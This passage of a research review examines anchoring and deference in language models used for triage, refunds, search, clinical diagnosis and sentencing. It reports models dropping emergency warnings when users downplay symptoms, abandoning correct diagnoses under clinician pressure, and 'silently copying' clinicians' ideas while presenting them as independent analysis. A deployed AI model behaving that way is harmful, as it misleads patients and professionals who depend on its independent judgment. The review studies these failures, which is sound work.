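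Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that the answer format strongly affects the measured error rate. On the four emergency vignettes, six models gave insufficiently urgent advice in 17 percent of responses to the original prompt. When the cases were put in a patient's words, the rate was 21 percent if the models had to answer with one letter and 50 percent if they could answer freely. But all the free answers scored as insufficiently urgent told the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed with the original study's judgment that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

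Sixty percent of the free answers were conditional, such as advice to go to the emergency department if blood sugar was above a certain level. A friend's remark could have an anchoring effect by raising that level without changing the letter a judge assigns. It could also change the letter a model chooses when its advice has barely changed. Nobody has yet compared free answers with and without the remark.

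### Patients who play down their own symptoms

*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the conversations OpenAI described. It tested three health chatbots in use on WhatsApp: a hearing service in South Africa, a diabetes coach in Kenya and a respiratory screening service in India. A language model played the users for up to ten turns, with personas that local staff had checked against real conversations.

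The chatbots usually recognised an emergency at first but often withdrew the warning when the user played down the symptoms. One simulated user, 32 weeks pregnant, reported that her baby was moving less. After the chatbot urged her to get care, she mentioned a couple of small movements and suggested that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot agreed that this could be normal. In Kenya, the warning initially stayed in place under such pressure in only 2 of 9 scenarios. After the developers changed the instructions and the surrounding software, it stayed in place in all 9.

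This looks more like deference to the user than anchoring, since the user gave their own opinion after the chatbot's first answer. The users did add some clinical information, although Mittal and colleagues say they added none. A few felt movements or bleeding that has stopped are facts, even if they don't make it safe to wait. To separate the effect of these facts from that of the user's pressure, an experimenter could put the same facts in the user's first message. If the chatbot still tells that user to go to hospital, the facts alone don't explain why it later backed down.

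Some of the failures came from the software around the model. One part of the Kenyan system closed the conversation when a user said "thanks", even if a warning was still open. During the first three rounds of testing there, the chatbot kept details from the previous simulated user and addressed a farmer as a new mother. This fault may have affected the early results, and it shows how one person's details could become an anchor in another person's case. The researchers include staff of the company behind the test method and of the organisations that run the chatbots, so independent replication would be useful.

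### Past decisions as anchors

A company that handles refunds or insurance claims can show a model how staff decided similar requests. Each past case contains facts and a decision, and either could influence the model. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*.

They paraphrased nine real policies, including those of Steam, Airbnb and Best Buy, and wrote requests to be decided under them. They kept 65 close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some of four attempts and denied in others. For each request they wrote six near-copies, three with facts that called for approval and three with facts that called for denial. DeepSeek then decided the original request after a lookup tool returned one of these sets of three. The tool's results showed all three near-copies as approved, all three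 as denied, or no decisions.

In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game after three hours of play because an update had removed a feature the store had advertised. Steam guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play and reviews other requests individually. DeepSeek approved the refund in all six attempts when three past cases were marked as approved, but in none of six when the same cases were marked as denied.

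The table shows the percentage of requests approved across all 65 close calls. Without any past cases, DeepSeek approved 55.1 percent.

| Decision shown with the past cases | Facts that call for approval | Facts that call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| None | 33.1 | 59.2 |
| Denied | 5.6 | 28.7 |

Changing the recorded decisions from denials to approvals raised approval by an average of 41.7 percentage points. But when only the facts of past cases were shown, without decisions, approval was 26.2 points lower if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial. One possible reason is that a customer who has played for three hours looks less deserving beside three who have played for less than two. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 32.7 and 21.0 points.

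An accurate archive contains deserving cases marked as approved and undeserving ones marked as denied. DeepSeek's approval rate was 44.1 percent with the approved cases and 28.7 percent with the denied ones, a difference of 15.4 points. An experiment that compared only these two conditions would show a modest pull toward past decisions, but not the two larger effects that partly cancel out. Both rates are below the 55.1 percent baseline, so even correctly decided past cases made DeepSeek stricter.

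Following a recorded decision can be sensible when staff may use their discretion, because an earlier approval shows how they use it and customers in the same position should get the same answer. But some of the relabelled cases contradicted the written rules. One past case in the game example asked for a refund of in-game currency, which the policy excludes, so marking it as approved is evidence of a mistake rather than leniency.

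The influence of the past cases' facts is harder to defend. Three people judged 40 of the requests using only the written policy. The facts of the past cases shifted DeepSeek's decisions by 24.6 points on requests these judges would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny. If the comparison had only helped the model notice real weaknesses, it should have mattered mainly for the requests the judges would deny.

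Recorded decisions may have less influence in ordinary use, where a search is less likely to find near-copies. When Yao and colleagues used past cases based on a different request under the same policy, changing the recorded decisions moved approval by 9.0 points, compared with 42.7 for near-copies in the same run. The effect of the facts fell less, from 29.0 points with near-copies to 22.3. Recorded decisions also had less effect on requests that were not close calls, at 4.0 points compared with 11.5 for close calls. This fits the prediction from the estimation tests that suggestions have the most influence where a model is uncertain. The effect of recorded decisions persisted when the model reasoned before answering, at 37.5 points on a set of invented policies, compared with 55.1 without reasoning.

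### Agents that choose what to read

In the experiments with past cases, the researchers chose what the model saw. A search agent writes its own queries and chooses which results to open, so an early suggestion can also affect what evidence it collects. Xiao and Yu (2026) tested this in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, using ten models and small collections of documents invented so that no model could know the answers from training.

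One question was who had directed an invented symposium in 2003. The first page of results contained a document naming the right person, one naming the wrong person and an irrelevant one. Only the order of the right and wrong documents changed between conditions. The agent could make up to three calls, each to run a search or open a document. In a separate condition without search, the model received all the relevant documents in full, with either a right or a wrong one first.

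A second experiment put a suggestion in the question itself. The user named the wrong person as the likely answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. The table shows the results of both experiments for six of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | More wrong answers when the wrong document came first, searching | The same, all documents supplied | Accuracy lost after the user's wrong suggestion |
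|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 15.2 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 21.2 |

During search, the order of the results reliably affected nine of the ten models. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to be sure even of the direction of the effect. When the models received all the documents, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect. These are order effects, since only the order of the documents changed, although Xiao and Yu call the result anchoring.

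A test that puts all the evidence in one prompt could therefore miss a weakness that appears when the same model has to search. However, the two conditions differed in more than the need to search. In the paper's worked example, three of the five relevant documents name the right person, so a model that receives all five can follow the majority. An agent limited to three calls that searches once and opens one document on each side is left with a tie, which it may break by following the first search result. Giving the model just those two documents in full, in each order, would show whether the search itself matters.

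Favouring the first result can be rational, because real search engines try to put the most useful pages first, so position is normally some evidence of quality. In this experiment position gave no evidence of quality, but the agents were not told that. Some models mostly avoided favouring the first result by refusing to choose. GLM-5 named no answer in 89 percent of trials, which partly explains why its order effect was small.

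Recording which documents the agents opened helps explain their mistakes. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it opened the document supporting the right one, but in 43 percent of the other 142. It needed to read more. MiniMax M2.5 also needed to weigh the documents better, since it adopted the wrong answer in 66 percent of trials even after opening the right document.

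The user's wrong suggestion also changed how some models searched. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 points, and the share of trials in which its searches returned any evidence against the suggestion fell by 55.5 points. The agent tended to put the suggested name in its queries, and the simple keyword search then returned documents about that person. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened the opposing evidence about as often as it did without the suggestion but became less accurate. Xiao and Yu note that these drops in accuracy could reflect deference to the user as well as confirmation bias.

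As with the simulated patients who had diagnosed themselves, the model seems to lose some accuracy while it gathers evidence. A test that presents a fixed case in a single prompt cannot detect this loss. A lawyer's research agent that starts from the other side's figure might find mostly cases that support it, so its final estimate could be skewed even if it summarized those cases fairly.

### Products in law, valuation and bargaining

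Companies and institutions outside medicine already use AI for some of the tasks discussed in earlier sections, but no one appears to have published an anchoring test of these systems.

The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The system drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it before it takes effect. The amount claimed could anchor the draft award, though it is also partly informative because it may rest on invoices and a contract. A test could keep those documents the same and change only the amount claimed. The draft award could then anchor the human arbitrator's decision as well.

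Judges are known to use chatbots mostly for narrower tasks than choosing a sentence. In 2024 the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked several models what "physically restrained" means, in a case about a longer sentence for robbery. Official guidance for judges in England and Wales accepts AI for summarising documents but advises against using it for legal analysis. A question about a phrase's meaning contains no number to anchor on, but a summary of the two sides' arguments might. If the summary included the prosecutor's demand but left out the defence's, it would pass a one-sided anchor on to the judge even if the model never proposed a sentence.

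Zillow's Zestimate, one of the best-known automated home valuations, is a statistical estimate that does not come from a language model. It takes the listing price into account when a home is for sale. Zillow reports a typical error of about 2 percent for such homes and about 7 percent for homes that are not on the market. Part of that gap probably reflects a sound use of the listing price, since homes often sell for close to it. But the two groups also differ in other ways, such as how recent the information about the homes is. The test proposed earlier for language models, which varies the listing price of the same home, would work here too. If an appraiser asks a chatbot to review a Zestimate, the estimate becomes another anchor.

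Automated bargaining already involves real money, as in Walmart's negotiations with suppliers. An anchor could come from the opening offer, last year's contract price or any target the company gives its own agent. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, setting prices and dealing with customers. Employees talked it into discounts, but it did not take up one employee's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online. These episodes show that people's messages can influence an agent's prices, but nobody assigned the offers at random. A company could safely assign opening prices at random by having its own staff pose as suppliers of the same goods and cancel the deals afterwards.

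## Trials in which clinicians and models work on the same case

A patient who used ChatGPT Health received the model's advice directly, but a doctor or judge who uses a model as decision support has to combine its answer with their own opinion. This changes what counts as an error. If the model's answer is final, it is right for the model to move toward an informative anchor as far as the information justifies. But a doctor who asks for a second opinion already knows the first one. If the doctor's guess influences the model's answer, and the doctor then treats that answer as new evidence, the doctor is counting the same guess twice.

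### Agreement that adds little

Suppose doctors choose between two diagnoses in 1,000 cases and get 700 right. A model that reads only the case notes gets 800 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctors'. Now suppose the doctors type in their diagnosis first, and the model repeats it half the time.

| Outcome | Model reads only the notes | Model repeats the doctor half the time |
|---|---|---|
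| Both right | 560 | 630 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 180 |
| Only the doctor right | 140 | 70 |
| Only the model right | 240 | 120 |

When the model reads only the notes, it agrees with the doctor in 620 cases, and they are right in 560 of those, or 90 percent. When it copies some of the doctor's answers, they agree in 810 cases and are right in 630, or 78 percent. A doctor who doesn't know about the copying will still trust the agreement as if it were 90 percent reliable. Copying also triples their shared mistakes, from 60 to 180, so the model contradicts only 120 of the doctors' 300 errors instead of 240.

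The model's accuracy falls only from 80 to 75 percent, so testing the model alone would understate the problem. Disagreements are half as common, but they are as informative as before because the model is still right in 63 percent of them.

The same source can also influence a doctor and a model without either copying the other. If a triage nurse has written "heart failure" and the note sways both, their agreement partly reflects the nurse's opinion. Hiding the doctor's guess from the model would not prevent this.

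### How a clinician's list changes the model's list

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the first half of this loop, the clinician's pull on the model. They used 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and eight models, some with several reasoning settings, which made 21 versions in all. Each version listed three to seven possible diagnoses and recommended next steps, 20 times per case in each of three conditions:

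- The model saw only the case.
- The model also saw an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the correct one, and the expert's next steps.
- The model saw the same list without the correct diagnosis, along with next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest.

The models had instructions to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. They still listed at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 93.5 percent of runs when given the expert's list, compared with 65.8 percent without it. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3 percent without the expert's list to 53.8 percent with it.

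The expert's list raised the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and the increase was significant for all 21 versions. The misleading list lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was significant for 14 versions. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but did not fall for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning.

On these averages, sharing the clinician's list with the model improves the model's list overall if the clinician's list contains the correct diagnosis in more than about 21 percent of cases. But overall improvement is the wrong test for a second opinion. The model is most useful when the clinician has missed the diagnosis, and in those cases sharing the list does harm. A clinician who has already listed the correct diagnosis learns little when the model repeats it, although the model may help by ranking it first.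 As Lopez and colleagues acknowledge, some of the 20.4-point gain is also copying, since a model that reproduced the expert's whole list would include the correct diagnosis whenever the expert had.

The misleading condition was also fairly mild. It removed the correct diagnosis but, unlike the planted sentences in BiasMedQA, did not steer the model toward a particular wrong one. A model could repeat several of the clinician's diagnoses and still add the correct one. Lopez and colleagues removed the correct diagnosis from every case, whereas real doctors mostly miss diagnoses in hard cases, where a model is more likely to miss them too, so the experiment does not show how many real errors a model would catch.

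More reasoning reduced the effect of the misleading list in some models. The list lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings. Qwen3-80B's score fell by 11.7 points without reasoning and by 3.9 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 1.6 to 4.9 points, and longer reasoning did not consistently help.

Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8 percent of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs. The 21 versions repeated an average of 32.1 percent of these steps at least once, but only 5.3 percent in more than half of the runs. The at-least-once figures therefore overstate the risk to a doctor who asks once.

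The clinician's influence does not explain all of the repetition. Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning recommended 39.0 percent of the mildly harmful steps at least once after seeing them. But its recommendations overlapped with the harmful steps hardly more than when it saw only the case, so it would probably have recommended most of the ones it repeated without seeing them.

Lopez and colleagues distinguish this silent copying from sycophancy because the model presents the clinician's ideas as its own analysis instead of openly agreeing with them. A doctor would find this harder to notice. However, the experiment does not separate anchoring from deference to the user, because it had no condition in which the same list was attributed to an absent colleague.

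### What it means when the model gives in

In a second experiment, the conversation continued. The model chose a final diagnosis from its list, and the clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had been wrong, or for a plausible wrong one if it had been right. The table shows how often the models switched to the clinician's diagnosis.

| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Ratio |
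|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 4.2 |

The ratio in the last column shows how much a doctor can learn from the model switching to the doctor's answer. Suppose the doctor and the model give different answers, one of which is right, and both are equally likely to be the right one. If GPT-4o then switches to the doctor's answer, the probability that the doctor is right rises only from 50 to 51 percent. If GPT-5 with reasoning switches, the probability rises to 81 percent.

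Reasoning made GPT-5's agreement more informative, but it also made the model resistant to correction. With reasoning, GPT-5 kept its wrong diagnosis in nearly three quarters of the conversations in which the clinician argued for the right one. This is the opposite mistake to anchoring, and a test that used only wrong suggestions would have counted the same resistance as a strength.

Models were not always more likely to adopt a clinician's wrong diagnosis when the clinician gave reasons for it. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 45.7 percent of conversations when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one, and in 16.5 percent when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning showed the opposite pattern, giving up the correct diagnosis in 42.9 percent of conversations when the clinician gave reasons and in 73.9 percent when the clinician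 gave none. An unexplained assertion provides less evidence than an argument does, so Sonnet's pattern is hard to justify as a response to evidence.

### Who goes first

No real doctor took part in these conversations. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) studied 70 US physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, to test the effect of whether the physician or the model gave an opinion first. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, is a senior author of both studies.

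The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 physicians gave each case to the model and could use its analysis from the start. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using their usual resources, such as medical reference sites, then gave the model the case and their answers, and then revised or kept those answers. In both groups, the model could produce a table comparing its analysis with the physician's.

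Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 75% |
| Physicians first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first, then physicians | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90 percent for the model alone, close to the median of 89.5 percent. Both ways of using the model led to higher scores than the usual resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

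This advantage does not show that seeing the model first improves reasoning. The model alone scored higher than the physicians, so moving toward its answers would usually have raised a physician's score. It would lower the score if the model were less accurate than the physician. Everett and colleagues could not test this because they did not plant errors.

The model's answers appeared to shift toward the physician's when it had seen them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model had seen the physician's answers in 29 and had not in the other 29. All three diagnoses given by the physician appeared in the model's list in 48 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent.

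The instructions had told the model to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. However, those answers were already in the prompt, so the instruction could not ensure that the model's analysis was independent of them.

Everett and colleagues decided to make this comparison only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and their sample covered just two of the six cases. The model listed five diagnoses, so it could include all three of the physician's and still add two of its own. The overlap therefore does not show that the model dropped a correct diagnosis. But Lopez and colleagues saw a similar change when they gave GPT-4o real answers from this trial. The share of runs with at least three matching diagnoses rose from 8.3 to 79.4 percent.

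Among the physicians who answered first, 97 percent said seeing the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own diagnoses. Some of that confidence may have been false confirmation, because those diagnoses were often already in the model's input when it recommended them. Some of it was probably justified, since the physicians' scores also rose. Researchers could separate the two by showing physicians a model answer generated either with or without their diagnosis in the input, and comparing how confident they became when they were wrong. No published trial appears to have done this.

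### When the model's advice is wrong

*Automation bias* means accepting a system's output without checking it enough. When a model copies a doctor's mistake, the copied mistake does harm only if the doctor then relies on it, and automation bias could lead the doctor to do so. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described automation bias in aviation.

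*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to read GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations, and the others to versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

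The group with the original recommendations scored 84.9 percent and the group with planted errors scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. According to the trial's registry entry, as reproduced by Syfrah (2025), the most accurate leading diagnosis earned 18 points, while each plausible diagnosis on the physician's list earned 1. The score therefore depended heavily on the leading diagnosis, which was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

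The average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the three unaltered recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole difference came from the other three cases, where it was about 28 points. The average also includes physicians who never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT.

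It is less clear that the physicians failed to check the advice. They had good reason to expect GPT-4o to be accurate, and advice that is wrong in half of all cases is unusual. A physician could have compared the recommendation carefully with the case and still found it persuasive. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

Another simulated study does have such a baseline. As *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes it, 223 health professionals made less accurate decisions with incorrect AI support than with no support. Correct support made an accurate decision ten times as likely. (That figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability that starts above 10 percent cannot rise tenfold.)

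*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave radiologists some protection. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
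|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Some of each drop could be because the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read. A group that rated the same images without suggestions would show whether they were.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated how much weight pathology experts gave to an AI's prediction. The experts made a numerical estimate on their own and another after seeing the prediction. Across 560 observations, the experts' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 in their second estimates, and the AI's predictions had a weight of 0.44. At these weights, a prediction 20 points higher would raise the second estimate by about 9 points.

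The value of 0.44 is about right under the weighting formula used earlier for house prices if the AI is slightly less accurate than the expert. It may also overstate the AI's influence. If the AI was fairly accurate, experts who looked again and corrected their own mistakes would have moved toward its predictions anyway. Randomly changing the predictions shown to experts would rule out this explanation.

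Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had PreA's help from notes by doctors who did not, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

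This is evidence against widespread copying, but it could miss the cases that matter most. If a chatbot usually reaches the same diagnosis as the doctor, the notes won't show whether the doctor followed it. And the average note hardly changes if the chatbot misleads the doctor in one consultation out of a hundred. The trial in Pakistan could detect such an influence because the researchers had planted the errors themselves.

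### Judges, appraisers and negotiators

The largest trial of a language model with judges, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), measured case resolutions and appeals rather than anchoring. It randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in its use, the second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course. In a district with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved about 6.3 percent more cases, while appeals fell slightly.

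These results do not show whether a model's suggestion changed any judgment. A stable appeal rate would not rule that out, because a slightly longer sentence might still be within the normal range. The judges used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, so they had less chance of being anchored by a number than if they had asked it to recommend a sentence.

Other studies examine algorithms that score a defendant's risk of reoffending. These are not language models, but they also give judges a recommendation. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, describes the first randomised field trial of such scores, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges followed the recommendation 70 percent of the time, but their error rates did not change significantly. Judges would often have made the same decision without the recommendation, so the 70 percent does not measure its influence. The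 review reports no evidence of over-reliance in the research so far.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes an analysis of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia. When the software recommended an alternative to prison, low-risk offenders were 16 percent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes and 6 percent more likely for larceny. However, the recommendations were not randomly assigned, and the state had introduced them to change sentences.

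In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 people with experience in law enforcement or law, including some judges. The study comes closer to an anchoring experiment because it compares sources of advice. When choosing a sentence, respondents used an algorithm's advice as much as a judge's, but they relied most on prosecutors and experienced probation officers. If a model anchored on a prosecutor's demand and recommended the same sentence, these professionals would seem to have a second source for the advice they already trusted most.

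In a large experiment, Grgić-Hlača and Ali (2024, *(De)Noise*) found that machine advice changed people's estimates of house prices. *Comparables XAI* (2026) reports what five property professionals said about their work and a proposed tool, but it includes no trial of the tool's effect on their valuations.

Two experiments test AI help for negotiators. *ACE* (2024) reports on 390 online participants, some of whom received feedback from a model between two practice negotiations. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people bargained in groups with or without AI help. An AI adviser changed the group's result by 0.006 from a baseline of 0.537. The standard error was 0.040, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Neither experiment varied the other side's opening offer to see whether it influenced the person through the model's advice.

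Medicine therefore appears to be the only one of these fields in which researchers have planted errors in a language model's advice, or changed who answers first, and then measured what professionals decided. The arithmetic of counting one opinion twice also applies to judges and appraisers, but the medical percentages do not. A diagnosis is a choice between categories that a doctor can often test, while a judge's sentence is a point on a scale, with no later result to correct it. False confirmation could therefore last longer in court, but how often it occurs there is unknown.

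Researchers could run a trial with judges without knowing the correct sentence. Each judge would write down a provisional sentence for a fictional case in which the prosecutor demands either 24 or 72 months. An assistant would then recommend a sentence after seeing the demand, the judge's provisional figure, both or neither. Comparing the gap between final sentences under the two demands across these conditions would show how much of the prosecutor's influence came through the assistant. The judges' confidence ratings would show whether they felt more certain when the assistant repeated a figure it had been shown. As a simpler first step, Mehmood and colleagues could check their existing chat logs to see how often judges tell JudgeGPT their own view before asking for its opinion.

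## Tested ways of reducing the effect

A good remedy for anchoring would stop arbitrary numbers from influencing a model's answer without making it ignore evidence. A model that disregarded every figure in its prompt would have an anchoring index of 0, but it would be of little use to an appraiser with a reliable listing price. Most tests of remedies measure only whether anchoring decreases.

Researchers have tried changing the instructions, asking for a different kind of answer, and controlling what the model sees before it answers.

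### Instructions, warnings and examples

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) used 62 questions from Play the Future, a game in which people predict things such as temperatures and share prices. Each prompt gave a fact, such as last Sunday's temperature, and some added a low or high hint. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people in an earlier study of the same questions.

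Lou and Sun tried four changes to the prompt on the 12 questions with the strongest hints, which were predictions attributed to someone from the game company. The table shows the average anchoring index, calculated from their results for each question.

| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
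| Ignore the hint | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the instructions clearly helped. The increases for GPT-4o may be chance, since there were only 12 questions.

A model knows little about next Sunday's weather, so moving toward the hint could be sensible when the user gives no instruction about it. If the user tells the model to ignore the hint, it should have no effect on the answer, and the correct index is 0. Even with this instruction, both models' answers to one question differed by the full 8 units between the two hints. The instruction's wording may have made this worse, because it described the hint as an expert's answer.

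Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of remedies on two small models, using their SynAnchors questions. The table shows the share of questions they counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Tell the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Add background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Let the model revise its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
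| Have the model set its own standard before answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |
| Train the model further on unanchored conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |

Having Llama set its own standard first produced the largest improvement, halving its rate on the two-step questions from 38.3 to 19.0 percent. However, its rate on questions with irrelevant numbers rose from 29.0 to 33.3 percent. Qwen's rate likewise fell from 43.3 to 34.5 percent on the two-step questions and rose from 35.0 to 50.0 percent on the others. A good remedy should work best on irrelevant numbers, because they should never affect the answer. But the measure for those questions also counts ordinary variation between runs, so the increases may only mean that the extra reasoning made the answers less stable.

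Warnings worked better on the medical exam questions of BiasMedQA. Schmidgall and colleagues wrote a different warning for each kind of misleading sentence they planted in the questions. When the sentence was about what doctors most often diagnose, for example, they warned the model that the most common diagnosis is not always correct. Warnings raised average accuracy by 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points in five of the six models and made no difference to PMC-Llama. GPT-3.5 gained 6.1 points, about a third of the 17.8 it had lost because of the planted sentences. In practice, a user would have to know which kind of misleading suggestion the file contained to choose the matching warning.

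Researchers also tried adding worked examples to the prompt. One version showed the model a question containing a planted sentence, along with a wrong answer influenced by that sentence. Another version added a second question, answered correctly despite its planted sentence. With both examples, GPT-4's average accuracy on the altered questions rose from about 67.6 to 75.2 percent. Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points, perhaps because the model could handle only a limited amount of text and the examples made the prompts longer.

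GPT-4's result with the examples is suspiciously good, because it scored only 72.7 percent on the original questions, which had no planted sentence. The examples may have made it better at exam questions in general. They may also have taught it to reject whichever answer the last sentence named, which would rule out one wrong option in every question because the planted answer in BiasMedQA is always wrong. In a hospital, the same habit would lead the model to reject clinicians' correct diagnoses too. A fair test would add the same examples to the original questions and to questions with a correct suggestion.

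Prompts designed to reduce these effects had similarly mixed results against the order effect in the Polish criminal cases and against anchoring in the simulated negotiations. Reasoning models showed somewhat less anchoring on the SynAnchors questions, but not consistently less in the negotiations.

### Opposing figures and opposing arguments

Lou and Sun had more success when they showed GPT-4 the low and high predictions together. When asked about the temperature in Ottawa, GPT-4 answered 68 degrees Fahrenheit without seeing a prediction and 68.5 after seeing predictions of both 60 and 76. On 8 of the 12 questions, the two predictions lay on either side of GPT-4's original answer, and showing both brought its answer back close to the original.

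On the other four questions, the answer stayed far from the original answer. In one, GPT-4 answered 234,700 without the predictions and about 453,500 with both. When it reasoned step by step with only one prediction, its answers averaged about 522,600 with one and 381,500 with the other, and the midpoint of these averages is about 452,000. GPT-4 therefore seems to have settled near the middle of the two predictions. The method cancels the anchors only if their midpoint is a good answer.

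Even the original answer of 68 degrees is a doubtful standard. The prompt also gave last Sunday's temperature as 68, so GPT-4 may have returned to an earlier anchor.

A court could not rely on this method, because the parties choose the figures. If a model settles near the midpoint of the two demands, a prosecutor can raise the recommended sentence by demanding more, as happened with the law students in Mainz.

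Research on people suggests a different remedy, considering the opposite, in which people list reasons why the anchor might be wrong. Jhang cites Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) as proposing it. The closest test on models used one of the BiasMedQA warnings, which told the model to look for evidence against its initial hypothesis as well as for it. Schmidgall and colleagues paired this warning with the sentence about the model's own earlier confidence. That sentence had lowered GPT-4's score by only 0.2 points, so there was almost no loss for the warning to reverse. Considering the opposite is still only a proposal for numerical anchors in language models.

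### Asking for several estimates

People sometimes make better estimates when they guess more than once and average the results. Jhang tested a version of this on six model configurations in autumn 2026. The model gave five estimates in a single reply, each with a weight for how likely it was. The weights added up to 1, and the program calculated the weighted average. If a model gives 80, 90, 100, 110 and 140 with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 102.

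The main test used 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new ones. Each question had one version with no anchor and four with an anchor. The anchor was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5, and the prompt attributed it either to a random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. Each of the five versions ran twice, once asking for a single answer and once asking for five estimates, for 500 calls per configuration.

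Jhang calls the anchoring index for the reliable source minus the index for the random numbers *source selectivity*.

Suppose the true value is 100, so the anchors are 150 and 66.7. A model answers 102 and 98 after the random numbers, and 125 and 85 after the reliable source. On the logarithmic index, the pull is 0.05 for the random numbers and 0.48 for the reliable source, so selectivity is 0.43.

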